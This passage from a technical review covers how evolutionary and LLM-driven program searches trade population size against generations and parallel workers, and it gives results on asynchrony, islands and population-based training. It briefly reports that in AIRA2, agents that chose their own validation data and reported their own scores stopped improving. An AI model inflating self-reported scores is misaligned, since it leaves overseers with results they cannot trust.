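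One problem was to recognise which of 958 final tic-tac-toe boards player X had won. With 50 programs per generation, the standard method found a perfect program in 12 of 50 runs. One run with 1,000 programs per generation and one with 2,000 both failed after about 100 generations. Gathercole then tested each generation on a changing subset of the boards, mainly those that earlier programs had got wrong or had not been tested on recently. With this change, all 50 runs with 50 programs per generation succeeded.

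But the large populations also succeeded with this method, in far fewer generations. The runs with small populations took 8,577 generations on average, the run with 1,000 programs took 196 and the run with 2,000 took 131. All of them needed between 39 and 52 million checks of a program against a board, so they would take about equally long on a single processor. With a worker for every program, the largest population would finish about 33 times sooner than the smallest, even though each of its tests covered twice as many boards. This comparison rests on one run at each of the larger sizes, and those runs used an older, flawed set of operations.

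The second problem was to diagnose thyroid disease from patient data. Eight runs with 50 programs and the subset method averaged 35 errors on 3,428 new cases. A single run with 5,000 programs made 34, and one with 10,000 made 25. The best small run made 23, so small populations "can beat" large ones here, but the average small run did not. Gathercole suggests that small populations work well when a problem allows many small improvements, because small improvements are much more likely than large ones. He also suggests that large populations are worthwhile when improvements are rare. The $1/p$ rule from the previous section leads to the same advice.

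Long runs can also waste compute. *Population Implosion in Genetic Programming* (Luke, Balan and Panait, 2003) reports a finding from an earlier paper, *When Short Runs Beat Long Runs* (Luke, 2001). On symbolic regression, where the search looks for a formula that fits some data, it was better to split a run of more than 32 generations into two or more shorter ones.

The 2003 paper compares different ways of dividing the same number of tests between population size and generations. With about 52,000 tests on symbolic regression, the average error was 0.373 for a population of 125 run for over 400 generations, 0.063 for a population of 2,048 run for about 26, and 0.102 for a population of 4,096 run for about 13. The best population size rose with the number of tests. Of the three fixed sizes that Luke and colleagues tried at every number of tests, the smallest (1,024) did best on all four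 of their problems with about 25,000 tests, and the largest (2,048) did best on all four with about 100,000.

Luke and colleagues got even better results by starting with 2,048 programs and steadily reducing the population to zero. This was always among the best choices on the four genetic programming problems, though a small fixed population did better on two numerical problems. They suspect that late generations achieve little because the programs have become too similar or filled up with useless code. An extra generation may add almost nothing in a real search with too little variety, although it always adds something on average in the simple models of the previous section.

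GPUs have since made far larger populations practical. Haut, Basin and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Population Size on the Performance of BEAGLE GPU-Based Genetic Programming Runs*, gave every search 15 minutes to find one of seven physics formulas and varied the population from 100 to 100 million. Their system, Beagle, uses mutation without crossover. On a fairly modest server, it typically runs one generation of a million formulas in less than half a second, so 15 minutes is enough for about 1,800 generations.

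Populations of 1,000, 5 million and 10 million did best, though the best size differed between formulas. Populations of 10 million solved the most problems overall. For one formula, only searches with 5 or 10 million candidates succeeded consistently. *Galop* (2026) describes larger runs, with 100 generations and up to 2.1 billion programs on a single GPU. At these sizes, the old advice to use large populations for few generations is sometimes right again, but only because testing a formula takes almost no compute.

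### The search that found Lion

The most successful descendant of AutoML-Zero, described in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023), had much slower tests. It searched for optimisers, the part of a learning algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the model. Each test involved training a small neural network and took up to 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU V2 chips. Like AutoML-Zero, the search picked parents by tournament and removed the oldest program, but it kept a population of 1,000 and started from AdamW, a widely used optimiser, instead of from empty programs.

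Each search used 100 chips for about 72 hours. It generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but tested only 20,000 to 30,000, because most of the others were duplicates. Each chip therefore ran only 200 to 300 tests in a row, compared with millions or billions in AutoML-Zero. Duplicates took almost no time and could still become parents, so a line of descent could be longer than 200 to 300 programs.

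The results of identical searches varied so much by chance that Chen and colleagues ran five and kept the best program. Each search stopped improving after about 300,000 programs, but a new round that started from the best program so far made further progress. The whole effort used about 3,000 chip-days, half of them on the first five searches, so the second round must have used about as many as the first. If all the searches in a round ran in parallel, the two rounds took about six days. More chips could have added more searches to either round, but the second would still have had to wait for the first.

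Random search did badly here too. With four times the compute, it ended up well behind evolution, as did a search that only adjusted the constants in AdamW. In a separate trial on a task that needed less compute, the best of more than two million random programs was significantly worse than AdamW.

By the end of a search, about 70% of the statements in its programs had no effect. Chen and colleagues had allowed such statements on purpose. Each mutation could change only one statement, so a larger change had to build up over several generations. Because statements could have no effect, the parts of a larger change could accumulate without making the program worse.

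The search produced Lion, which mixes the current gradient with an average of past ones and keeps only the sign of each resulting number. Each update therefore moves every number in the model by the same amount, up or down. People had to simplify the evolved code to get this version. Lion needs less memory than AdamW, and on one large image dataset it reached the same accuracy with as little as a fifth of the training compute. Language models trained with Lion on a very large dataset had the same prediction error during training as those trained with a standard optimiser, but scored somewhat better on later tests. Google has used Lion in the system that predicts clicks on its search adverts.

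Lion has become an established optimiser. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) describes its results as better than or comparable to those of Adam and its relatives on several large tasks. The search method has been less successful. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) leaves it out of its experiments and calls it inefficient, because one Lion search needed up to 30,000 tests even with a good starting program. For algorithms that learn from rewards, every test usually requires simulations that take a lot of compute. Testing many different programs together on one GPU is also hard, because a GPU works best when it runs the same instructions on many pieces of data. Beagle avoids this problem by running each formula on hundreds of data points at once, but a formula needs no training before it can be scored.

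## Searches in which a language model writes the changes

AutoML-Zero could test thousands of programs per second on one processor core, partly because a random edit takes almost no computation. An edit written by a language model takes far more. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system in which language models rewrite programs, a budget of 20 dollars per problem. Each run produced 500 to 800 programs in about ten hours, or roughly one program a minute at 2.5 to 4 cents each.

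An edit written by a language model is far more likely to help than a random one, because the model has learnt from a great deal of existing code and can take earlier attempts and their scores into account. Xing and colleagues drew 512 independent rewrites from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for a circle-packing problem, and the best one reached on average 99% of the best published result. AutoML-Zero's random search needed about ten million programs to find one that could do linear regression. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but mutations clearly help far more often when a language model writes them, so by the $1/p$ rule such a search should need far fewer candidates per generation.

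### Proposals that resemble each other

The rule assumes that proposals are independent, but those from a single language model are not, because they come from the same training and often from nearly the same prompt. If ten candidates contain only three different ideas, the search runs ten tests but has only three ideas to choose from.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) covers 121 runs of 100 iterations each, from four systems and 16 mathematical and programming tasks. In the median run, about 30% of added lines were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically about five iterations before. This share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

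They also picked 36 programs that had set a new best score and gave a model each program's original prompt ten more times. The new programs were almost never identical to the originals, but they reached a median of 76% of the original score. So different code from the same prompt is often about equally good. However, the figure overstates how easy it is to repeat a breakthrough, because a program that only matched its parent could also come close to the original score.

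Long runs can make the problem worse. In *PACEvolve*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran searches of 1,000 iterations for a formula that describes an oscillator. A run that had no good formula after the first few iterations was unlikely to find one later. They suspect that the record of earlier attempts in the prompt leads the model to propose similar ideas. Their system removes weak ideas from the prompt, checks whether a new idea really differs from the old ones, and returns to an earlier state when progress stalls. Over ten runs, its typical error was about a third of the best competing system's.

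Better models may not solve this. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares one long attempt at a benchmark question with several parallel ones. Newer models generally gained less from parallel attempts. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, three of them scored lower with ten attempts than with one long attempt. This is only indirect evidence about evolutionary search, because there a fitness test scores every candidate.

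### Depth and breadth on three geometric tasks

Xing and colleagues measured the trade-off directly on three tasks:

- Circle packing: fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.
- Point distances: place 16 points so that the smallest distance between any two is as large as possible relative to the largest.
- Triangles: place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

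Xing and colleagues used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They divided a budget of $C = T \times N$ model calls into $T$ generations of $N$ candidates, with one call per candidate. All children in a generation came from the best program so far. Budgets ranged from 8 to 512 calls, but the two smallest models had at most 128. For each budget, they tried $T$ = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to $C$, from a single generation (best-of-$N$) to a chain of single candidates. They repeated every setting with ten random seeds. On each task, a score of 1 matches the best published result.

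The next table gives average scores with 512 calls. The last column is the probability that chance alone would produce such a large gain from depth, adjusted for choosing the best split after seeing the results.

| Task | Model | Best-of-$N$ | Best split | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | Qwen3-8B | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.13 |
| Circle packing | Qwen3-14B | 0.926 | 0.980 | 0.07 |
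| Circle packing | Llama | 0.843 | 0.843 | 1.00 |
| Point distances | Qwen3-8B | 0.944 | 0.960 | 0.64 |
| Point distances | Qwen3-14B | 0.867 | 0.981 | below 0.001 |
| Point distances | Llama | 0.673 | 0.843 | 0.23 |
| Triangles | Qwen3-8B | 0.339 | 0.672 | 0.002 |
| Triangles | Llama | 0.047 | 0.253 | 0.013 |

Depth helped most on the triangle task, where it doubled the 8B model's score. On the other two tasks, its benefit shrank as the budget grew. With 128 calls, the 8B model's best split beat best-of-$N$ by 0.119 on circle packing and 0.102 on point distances. With 512 calls, it led by only 0.009 and 0.016. Four times as many candidates in a single generation therefore made up for almost all the missing generations on these tasks.

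To describe the whole grid, Xing and colleagues fitted a formula to the average score $V$, which can be written with a constant $k$ as

$$\ln(1-V) = k + a\ln T + (b + c\ln T)\ln N.$$

The left side measures the gap between the search's score and the best published result. The more negative $a$ is, the more each doubling of the generations shrinks the gap, and $b$ does the same for breadth. A negative $c$ means that depth and breadth make each other more valuable. For the 8B model, the fits were:

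| Task | $a$ (depth) | $b$ (breadth) | $c$ (interaction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | −0.602 | −0.496 | −0.027 |
| Point distances | −0.208 | −0.290 | −0.106 |
| Triangles | −0.363 | −0.168 | −0.012 |

On circle packing, $c$ is indistinguishable from zero, so the gap shrinks roughly like $T^{-0.6}N^{-0.5}$. A search with half as many generations needs about 2.3 times the breadth to reach the same score, or only about 15% more calls. On the triangle task, it needs about four times the breadth, or twice as many calls. At these small budgets, extra breadth therefore helps much more than it would under the theory's logarithm.

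On point distances, the interaction makes a balanced split the best one. For a fixed budget, the formula gives the smallest gap when

$$\ln T = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln C + \frac{a-b}{2c},$$

so the best number of generations grows with the square root of the budget. With 512 calls, this comes to about 15 generations of 33 candidates for the 8B model and 56 generations of nine for the 14B model. The exact split matters little. With the 8B model, a search can have 2.6 times too many or too few generations and the gap is only 10% larger.

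The formula is only a rough summary. For the 8B model's best-of-512, it gives about 0.96 on circle packing and 0.91 on point distances, but the measured scores were 0.99 and 0.94. It also fits Llama's circle-packing results poorly. Xing and colleagues do not claim that it would predict results on new tasks.

### Why the best split differs between tasks

To find out why runs get stuck, Xing and colleagues read the programs from ten purely sequential runs per task with the 8B model. On circle packing, the model either placed the circles in rows by hand, which never scored above about 0.89, or called a standard numerical optimiser, which reached about 1. One run switched to the optimiser at generation 13 and another only at generation 438, but every run that scored above 0.99 had switched. A long enough chain of single candidates usually makes this switch, so depth alone works well.

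On point distances, the good solution was a simple construction with five points on an inner circle and 11 on an outer one, which scores 0.96 without any optimisation. Programs that used an optimiser tended to end in poor arrangements that were hard to improve. One run adopted such a program at generation eight, with a score of 0.67, and rejected every child in the remaining 504 generations. Testing more candidates early makes it more likely that one of them uses the good construction before the search settles on a bad one, and later generations can then refine the good one. This explanation fits the measurements, but it rests on a small number of runs.

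Because identical runs can end so differently, Xing and colleagues also tried moving calls between runs. Their allocator, BaSE, keeps ten runs going and decides after each result which run gets the next call. It treats this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Runs with good scores get more calls, but runs it has rarely chosen still get an occasional call.

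With 512 calls, BaSE's average score was 12.3% higher than that of the best of three existing evolutionary systems. That figure uses the best of several bandit rules for each combination of model and task, so it somewhat overstates BaSE's advantage. Dividing the calls among the ten runs at random produced about a third of the gain, and favouring the promising runs produced the rest. BaSE also needed fewer steps. On point distances with the 8B model, one version reliably reached a score of 0.95 after 92 generations, compared with 485 for the single greedy search.

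### Simple sampling on nine mathematics problems

Gideoni and colleagues asked whether elaborate evolutionary systems are any better than simple sampling. They used nine problems on which Google had demonstrated AlphaEvolve, its system for evolving programs, which it has also applied to its AI training systems. Each method had a budget of 20 dollars per problem.

One simple method sampled independent programs from Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept the best, so its serial depth was 1. The other produced 20 programs per generation for up to ten generations, then restarted from scratch. Each new prompt included three programs chosen at random, regardless of score, from those in the previous generation that had run without errors. ShinkaEvolve tested one program per generation for hundreds of generations.

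Independent sampling tied with ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems and beat it on two. Simple sequential sampling tied with it on two and beat it on four. Both methods took one to three hours per problem because they could test many programs at once, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten hours.

Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, because running all three methods cost more than 70 dollars each time. Some of the differences were small, such as on one problem where lower is better and sequential sampling scored 1.519 to ShinkaEvolve's 1.522. A second run could easily have reversed a result like that, given how much identical runs varied in the study by Xing and colleagues. Gideoni and colleagues' confidence intervals account for chance variation in the simple methods but not in ShinkaEvolve. The simple methods also used the strongest model for every program, while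 ShinkaEvolve used a mixture of stronger and cheaper ones. This comparison is therefore good evidence that hundreds of generations gave no large advantage on these problems, but weak evidence about which method is best.

These programs could also do much of the searching themselves. Each had up to five minutes to run, and many solutions to such problems are numerical optimisers that take thousands of small steps. The steps inside a program run one after another and add to the evaluation latency, so independent sampling has a serial depth of 1 only in the outer search.

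How people set up a problem mattered more than the search method. On one problem, AlphaEvolve had improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods matched the new bound. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482.

Another reason why so few generations can be enough may be that successful lines of descent are short. In the traces that Pelleriti and colleagues collected from runs of 100 iterations, the line from the starting program to the final best one had a median of six edits on mathematical tasks and four on programming contests. The successful line in the GRPO search described earlier also had four steps.

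Much of the late progress on mathematics also came from tuning the numbers in programs. Pelleriti and colleagues adjusted only the numbers in 15 programs from the middle of a run, using a standard tuning method with 24 tests per program. Thirteen of the tuned programs were at least as good as the best program from the whole evolutionary run. A search could therefore replace some of its late generations with a short round of tuning.

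### How many programs AlphaEvolve tests at once

AlphaEvolve's concurrency setting is the number of programs it generates and tests at the same time. Google Cloud says this setting affects a run more than any other. Most users choose a value between 3 and 12, and Google Cloud recommends starting with 10.

At a concurrency of 1, every new program can build on the result of the last, so the search closes in on a nearby optimum but produces few programs per hour. At 3 to 12, some proposals start before the latest results are in, which adds variety without losing much feedback. Above about 12, most proposals do not benefit from each other's results. Google Cloud recommends 15 to 25 for problems with many local optima and advises against going above 30 because requests to the language model then have to queue. That limit reflects the service's capacity, so it does not show whether a larger search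 would find more.

Google Cloud's advice on concurrency also depends on how long the tests take. It suggests lower concurrency for tests under ten seconds, so that each program can build on the one before, and higher concurrency for tests over five minutes, to keep the machines busy. A test that trains a model usually takes more than five minutes, so a search that runs one test at a time would get very few results per day, even if each result improved the next proposal.

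### Searches that train models

The geometric and mathematical tasks have quick tests that usually give a program the same score each time. Testing a learning algorithm requires a training run, which takes longer and gives a slightly different score with each random seed. The results so far help us understand how language models propose changes, but they provide little evidence of how far extra machines can speed up a search for learning algorithms. Searches that train models during each test provide better evidence.

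Gideoni and colleagues ran one such comparison on ten competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. Each method had 24 hours and one GPU. Sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, an evolutionary system designed for these competitions, on six of the ten, and independent sampling did so on three. Sequential sampling and AIDE each beat the median human entry in eight competitions, compared with four for independent sampling. Building on earlier programs seems to have mattered more here than on the mathematics problems, though ten competitions are too few to be sure. Even the independent programs needed some serial work, because they almost never ran on the first attempt and the model had to debug them.

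Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test of extra machines, in *AIRA2*. Their system gives each GPU to an AI agent that takes a program from a shared population, improves it and trains the resulting model. They ran it on 30 Kaggle competitions for 72 hours, three times each, with different numbers of GPUs. They also tested a version with eight GPUs but no evolution, in which agents always started from scratch and the best result counted. The table gives each version's average percentile among human competitors, with a margin of error of about seven points.

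| Set-up | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 GPUs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8 GPUs, no evolution | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Eight GPUs did about as well in three hours as one GPU did in 24, which is consistent with linear speedup. But almost all of the gain came from the first four GPUs. Going from four to eight made no clear difference at 24 or 72 hours, while running for 72 hours instead of 24 added four to five points with either four or eight GPUs.

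Without evolution, eight GPUs levelled off at about the score that a single GPU with evolution reached in 72 hours. The seven extra GPUs saved time but did not raise the final score. Independent attempts therefore could not replace generations here, whereas best-of-$N$ could on circle packing.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula for the percentile $P$ after $t$ hours with $N$ GPUs:

$$P = 100\,\frac{g}{g+1}, \qquad g = 0.973\,\log_{10}(2.631\,t+1)\,\log_{10}(4.854\,N+1).$$

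Running time and the number of GPUs affect $g$ in the same way, each through a logarithm, so for a fixed number of GPU-hours $g$ is largest when the two terms inside the logarithms are equal. The best number of GPUs and the best running time therefore both grow with the square root of the budget. Under the formula, the best way to use 72 GPU-hours is to run six GPUs for 12 hours. With four times that budget, it is to run 12 GPUs for 24 hours.

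The same formula implies that reaching the 80th percentile would take about 141 hours with eight GPUs, 14 hours with 80, five hours with 800 and 2.6 hours with 8,000. The first tenfold increase in GPUs adds almost nothing to the total GPU-hours, but the last multiplies them by more than five and saves only a little over two hours.

These numbers are extrapolated from at most eight GPUs and are probably optimistic, since going from four to eight GPUs already helped less than the formula implies. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also chose a formula that allows a perfect score in any amount of time, given enough GPUs. That cannot be true when the time is shorter than one training run, and in their experiments a single program could run for up to nine hours.

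More generations also helped only when the scores were reliable, because a search that builds on a lucky score passes the mistake on to later generations. When agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, their average percentile stayed at about 56 between 24 and 72 hours. When the validation data was fixed and hidden from them, the average kept rising.

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used up to 100 agents on 12 tasks, including two in machine learning. On one of the machine learning tasks, classifying the nodes of a network, agents working alone averaged 52.0 points after six hours and 52.7 after 12. Two agents that shared notes for six hours, also 12 agent-hours in total, did about five points better. Extra time can therefore add little when a single agent keeps following the same approach.

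Teams of ten that shared notes averaged 79.0 on this task, compared with 69.1 for the best of ten independent agents. On all four tasks where very large teams were tested, one team of 100 scored lower than one of 64, and the best of ten separate teams of ten scored higher than both. On the other machine-learning task, choosing which data to label, the best of ten teams scored slightly below the best of 100 independent agents.

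Kaggle programs are only partly learning algorithms, because they mostly combine known models and training methods to suit one dataset, and a good combination may be useless on another. Searches that change how a language model trains are closer to a search for learning algorithms.

In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) let a team of agents change the training program of a small language model. The agents criticised each other's proposals before any test ran and shared a record of failures. The team needed 34 experiments to reach a result that took a single agent 65. When both started from a program the team had already improved, the team found seven further improvements, while the single agent found none in 100 experiments. Discussion between agents can make proposals less repetitive, which saves tests whether they run in parallel or one after another.

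Yan and colleagues applied their system to Modded NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. People had already cut the time from about 2,700 seconds to 142.8. The system cut it to 140.2 seconds through four successive groups of changes. These changes made data loading more efficient, gave some connections different starting values, changed the settings of the optimiser and other parts, and introduced a new schedule for the length of text used in training. Only some of them alter the learning algorithm itself.

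The improvement was just under 2%, on a program that people had already optimised heavily. At this speed, 1,000 tests in a row would take about 39 hours of training time. If each test took a day, the same sequence would take almost three years, however good the language model's proposals were.

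## Asynchronous workers and separate populations

A synchronous evolutionary search makes no new candidates until every test in the current generation ends, so workers that finish early stand idle. An asynchronous search gives each free worker a new candidate at once, based on the results so far. AIRA2 and population-based training both work this way. This keeps the workers busy, but a new candidate still cannot be created until its parent has been tested.

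### A hundred workers for a hundred hours

Suppose 100 workers run for 100 hours, and each test takes from one to ten hours, with all durations equally likely. The average test takes 5.5 hours, but the longest of 100 takes 9.9 hours on average. A synchronous search with 100 candidates per generation therefore completes ten generations, or 1,000 tests, and its workers are busy only 55% of the time. An asynchronous search keeps them busy nearly all the time and completes about 1,800 tests.

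An asynchronous search has no generations, so the closest measure of its serial depth is the length of a line of descent. If each new candidate is a mutated copy of the one just scored, a step takes 5.5 hours on average, and a typical line has 18 steps. If the search picks parents at random from the last 100 results, the average parent got its score 2.75 hours earlier, so a step takes 8.25 hours on average, and a typical line has 12 steps.

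| After 100 hours | Synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| Completed tests | 1,000 | about 1,800 |
| Time that workers are busy | 55% | nearly 100% |
| Steps in a typical line of descent | 10 | 12 to 18 |
| Steps if every test in the line takes ten hours | 10 | at most 10 |
| Steps if every test in the line takes one hour | 10 | up to 100 |

Asynchrony can only recover idle time, so here it increases the number of tests by a factor of at most 1.8, the ratio of the longest test time to the average. If the best algorithms take ten hours to test, a line of descent made up of them has no more generations after 100 hours than it would in a synchronous search.

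A synchronous search can also keep its workers busy by testing 1,000 candidates per generation, so that a worker that finishes one candidate can start another. But each generation would then take about 60 hours, so only one would finish in the 100 hours.

### Parents chosen on old results

When the asynchronous search in the example makes a new candidate, it cannot use scores from the 99 other tests still running. During a ten-hour test, the other workers deliver about 180 results. By the time a slow candidate gets its score, the search may have found much better parents than the one it came from.

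Guijt, Thierens and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Asynchrony on Parallel Model-Based EAs*, measured the effect in a simulated search for neural network designs with 64 processors. Their benchmark, NASBench 301, predicts a network's accuracy and training time, so the search doesn't have to train any networks. One of their methods, GOMEA, improves each candidate in a series of small changes and borrows parts from other candidates. GOMEA's synchronous version typically reached the target accuracy after 19.1 days of simulated time. In one run that Guijt and colleagues examined more closely, its processors were idle for 39 hours on average.

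An asynchronous version without this idle time took 19.4 days. It shared a candidate's improvements with the rest of the population only at the end of each series of changes, so other candidates borrowed from outdated versions. Sharing them during the series cut the time to 15.7 days. Guijt and colleagues conclude that outdated parents tend to have worse offspring, which can cancel the benefit of running more tests.

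A simpler genetic algorithm was faster in both synchronous and asynchronous modes. Its best version in each mode took 11.3 days, although the two versions used different selection rules. Keeping every processor busy therefore gave no advantage over a well-chosen synchronous search.

### Quick tests leave more offspring

In the 100-worker example, a candidate with a one-hour test can have several generations of descendants before a candidate with a ten-hour test gets its first score. An asynchronous search therefore tends to favour candidates that are quick to test, even if slower ones are better. This is called evaluation-time bias.

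Karns and Desell (2025), in *Evaluation Time Bias in Asynchronous Evolutionary Algorithms*, measured the bias in simulations with ten workers and a population of ten. Each candidate was a list of ten numbers, and the fitness function had two optima, A and B. They ran every setting a million times and counted how often the search ended up nearer to A.

| | A tests slower than B | All tests take equally long | A tests faster than B |
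|---|---|---|---|
| A and B equally good | 26% | 50% | 74% |
| B 1.5 times as deep as A | 18% | 39% | 64% |
| B 3 times as deep as A | 8% | 23% | 45% |

Lower values were better, so "depth" is how far an optimum lies below its surroundings. In the middle row, where B is the right answer, the search chose the wrong optimum in 39% of runs when test times were equal, and in 64% when tests at A took a sixth as long as tests at B. The bias can also help, since errors fell to 18% when the better optimum was quicker to test.

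Three remedies reduced the 64% error rate. Testing the whole starting population before the asynchronous phase began lowered it to 50%. A method from *A Frequency-based Parent Selection for Reducing the Effect of Evaluation Time Bias* (2021) lowered it to 45%. The method counts how often each candidate and its ancestors have reproduced, and picks those with the lowest counts as parents. The third remedy, SWEET, also reached 45%, by letting candidates reproduce while their own tests are still running.

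Scott, Coletti and colleagues introduced SWEET in *Avoiding Excess Computation in Asynchronous Evolutionary Algorithms*. In their simulation, copies of one good but slow candidate took over a population of fast, poor ones in 506 time units with SWEET, instead of 622. They also tried it on a controller for a simulated racing car, where good drivers take longer to test because they crash later. Over ten runs with each method, the typical results were about the same.

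SWEET can select a parent without waiting for its test, but then there is no evidence yet of whether the parent's mutation helped. The child has two untested mutations, and it's rare for both to help. SWEET can therefore spread a slow candidate's code sooner, but it doesn't make up for the missing feedback.

How much the bias matters also depends on how well the search makes new candidates. Guijt and colleagues looked for the smallest population that could solve an artificial problem, and varied how long the best solution took to test. With a crossover method that suited the problem, the search needed a population of 120 when the best solution was 100 times quicker to test than its exact opposite, and 218 when it was 100 times slower. With an unsuitable method, the required population rose from 968 to more than 57,000, and in the most extreme case the search failed.

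In NASBench 301, more accurate networks generally take longer to train, so Guijt and colleagues expected the bias toward fast-training networks to hurt asynchronous searches. It did not, apparently because this relationship disappears among the best networks. For learning algorithms, a fixed time limit on every training run would remove most of the bias and most of the idle time. But the limit would also change what the test measures, because an algorithm that learns slowly but ends up better would score badly.

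### Islands and migration

Workers can each have their own population instead of sharing one. These separate populations are called islands, and the occasional exchange of candidates between them is called migration. Without migration, the islands are independent searches. If every island sends its best candidate to every other island after each generation, they behave much like one large population.

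Lässig and Sudholt (2011), in *Analysis of Speedups in Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms for Combinatorial Optimization*, calculated how many islands can work efficiently between these extremes. In their basic model, each island keeps its best solution and tests one new candidate per generation. Suppose the islands form a ring, and each passes its best solution to the next after every generation. An improvement then reaches at least $k$ islands after $k-1$ generations. If each of those islands has a chance $p$ of finding the next improvement in a generation, the expected wait for it is at most

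$$k + \frac{1}{kp}.$$

The first term is the time for the last improvement to spread, and the second is the time to find the next one. The sum is smallest at $k = 1/\sqrt{p}$. For $p = 0.0001$, the best number of islands is 100, and the wait is at most 200 generations. More islands don't lower this limit, because the next improvement tends to appear before the last one has reached the extra islands.

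Speedup stays linear as long as spreading improvements doesn't take longer than finding them. *General Upper Bounds on the Running Time of Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms* (Lässig and Sudholt, 2012) extends this analysis to islands that exchange solutions less often. The next table gives the largest number of islands for which its formulas guarantee linear speedup at $p = 0.0001$, ignoring constant factors.

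| How islands are connected | Migration every generation | Migration every 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 100 | 10 |
| Square grid | 460 | 22 |
| Every island to every other | 10,000 | 100 |

The 10,000 in the last row is the same $1/p$ limit that applies to a single population. The best arrangement for problems like this one therefore spreads good solutions as fast as possible.

Too little migration wastes most of the workers. In the earlier example of a search that needs 50 improvements in sequence, each with $p = 0.0001$, a single island needs 500,000 generations on average. With 100 isolated islands, the fastest still needs about 340,000, because each island has to find all 50 improvements by itself. A ring of 100 islands that exchange solutions every generation needs at most about 10,000, and 100 fully connected islands need about 5,000.

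But too much migration can spread a mistake. Lässig and Sudholt show this for a network of two loops that meet at one junction, where the task is to find a route that uses every connection exactly once. The search builds the route one connection at a time. When the route reaches the junction, it continues into the other loop with probability at least two thirds, and the search then finishes fairly quickly. Otherwise it makes the mistake of closing the first loop too early, and the search has to move the route's starting point back to the junction by random steps, which takes far longer.

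With $m$ connections, the expected time for $N$ islands that rarely or never exchange solutions is at most on the order of

$$m^3 + 3^{-N}m^4$$

generations. The second term is the cost of getting stuck, multiplied by the chance that every island makes the mistake. For 100 connections and ignoring constants, one island needs about 34 million generations and five need 1.4 million, so five islands are 24 times as fast as one. If they exchange solutions too often, an island that has made the mistake can pass its route to all the others. More islands then reduce the time by at most a logarithmic factor.

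A better mutation helps even more here. If the search always adds new connections at the start of the route, the random steps disappear and the search needs only on the order of $m^2$, or 10,000, generations, however often the islands exchange solutions.

### What migration achieved in practice

*Repopulation Frequency as a Driving Factor in Bias Correction* (Singh, Lyu and Desell, 2026) tested a drastic form of exchange in an asynchronous search for neural networks that forecast sensor readings. The search had ten islands of ten networks each and a budget of 10,000 tests. At regular intervals, it emptied the worst island and refilled it with mutated copies of the best network from the best island.

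Doing this every 50 tests reduced the average error by 23% on data from a coal power plant, compared with never doing it. The reduction was 6% on flight data, which could be due to chance, and 1% on wind-turbine data. The networks for the coal data grew from an average of 59 connections to 143. Neither SWEET nor the method of counting offspring made a significant difference without these replacements.

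Singh and colleagues think that frequent replacement helps because it stops evaluation-time bias from building up. However, they did not run a synchronous search for comparison. Replacement may have helped simply because it moved workers from the worst island to the best one.

AutoML-Zero used gentler but larger exchanges. After every 100 to 10,000 tests, each worker sent 50 randomly chosen programs, half its population, to a central server and received 50 programs drawn at random from all workers. Real and colleagues measured the effect in a simplified, five-day version of their search.

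| Workers | Mean accuracy without migration | Mean accuracy with migration |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.700 | 0.701 |
| 100 | 0.700 | 0.704 |
| 1,000 | 0.703 | 0.707 |

With 1,000 workers, migration raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. The margins of error were 0.2 points without migration and 0.4 with it. The other three improvements that Real and colleagues made to the search raised accuracy more at this size. Recognising duplicate programs, for example, raised it by a further 1.7 points. With or without migration, none of the searches beat the neural network until they also had the duplicate check.

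If progress had depended mainly on finding a long series of rare improvements, migration should have helped far more, as in the example with 50 improvements. Each worker could test so many programs in five days that it may have found most of the useful improvements alone. Real and colleagues compared only this one exchange scheme with isolation, so a different rate of migration might have worked better. If each test took hours, an isolated worker could run only a few dozen in the same five days, so sharing improvements could help much more.

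## Population-based training: many rounds of selection in one training run

In population-based training (PBT), a worker whose model has fallen behind copies a better model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training), changes some hyperparameters and continues training from there. PBT therefore doesn't train a new model from scratch for every fitness test. The candidates are versions of one learning algorithm with different settings, not different programs.

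### The algorithm

Jaderberg and colleagues give every worker its own randomly initialised model and randomly drawn hyperparameters. Each worker then repeats five operations:

1. Step: update the weights, usually by gradient descent, using the worker's current hyperparameters.
2. Eval: score the model on the measure that matters, such as accuracy on held-out data.
3. Ready: check whether the model has trained long enough since the last change for its hyperparameters to have had an effect. If not, go back to the first operation.
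4. Exploit: compare the score with those of other workers and, if it is poor, copy the weights and hyperparameters of a better model.
5. Explore: after copying, change the hyperparameters a little and continue training.

The last two operations can take several forms. In one version, a worker in the bottom 20% copies a random worker from the top 20% and multiplies each hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2. In another, a worker picks another worker at random and copies it only if that worker's recent scores are better by a statistically significant margin.

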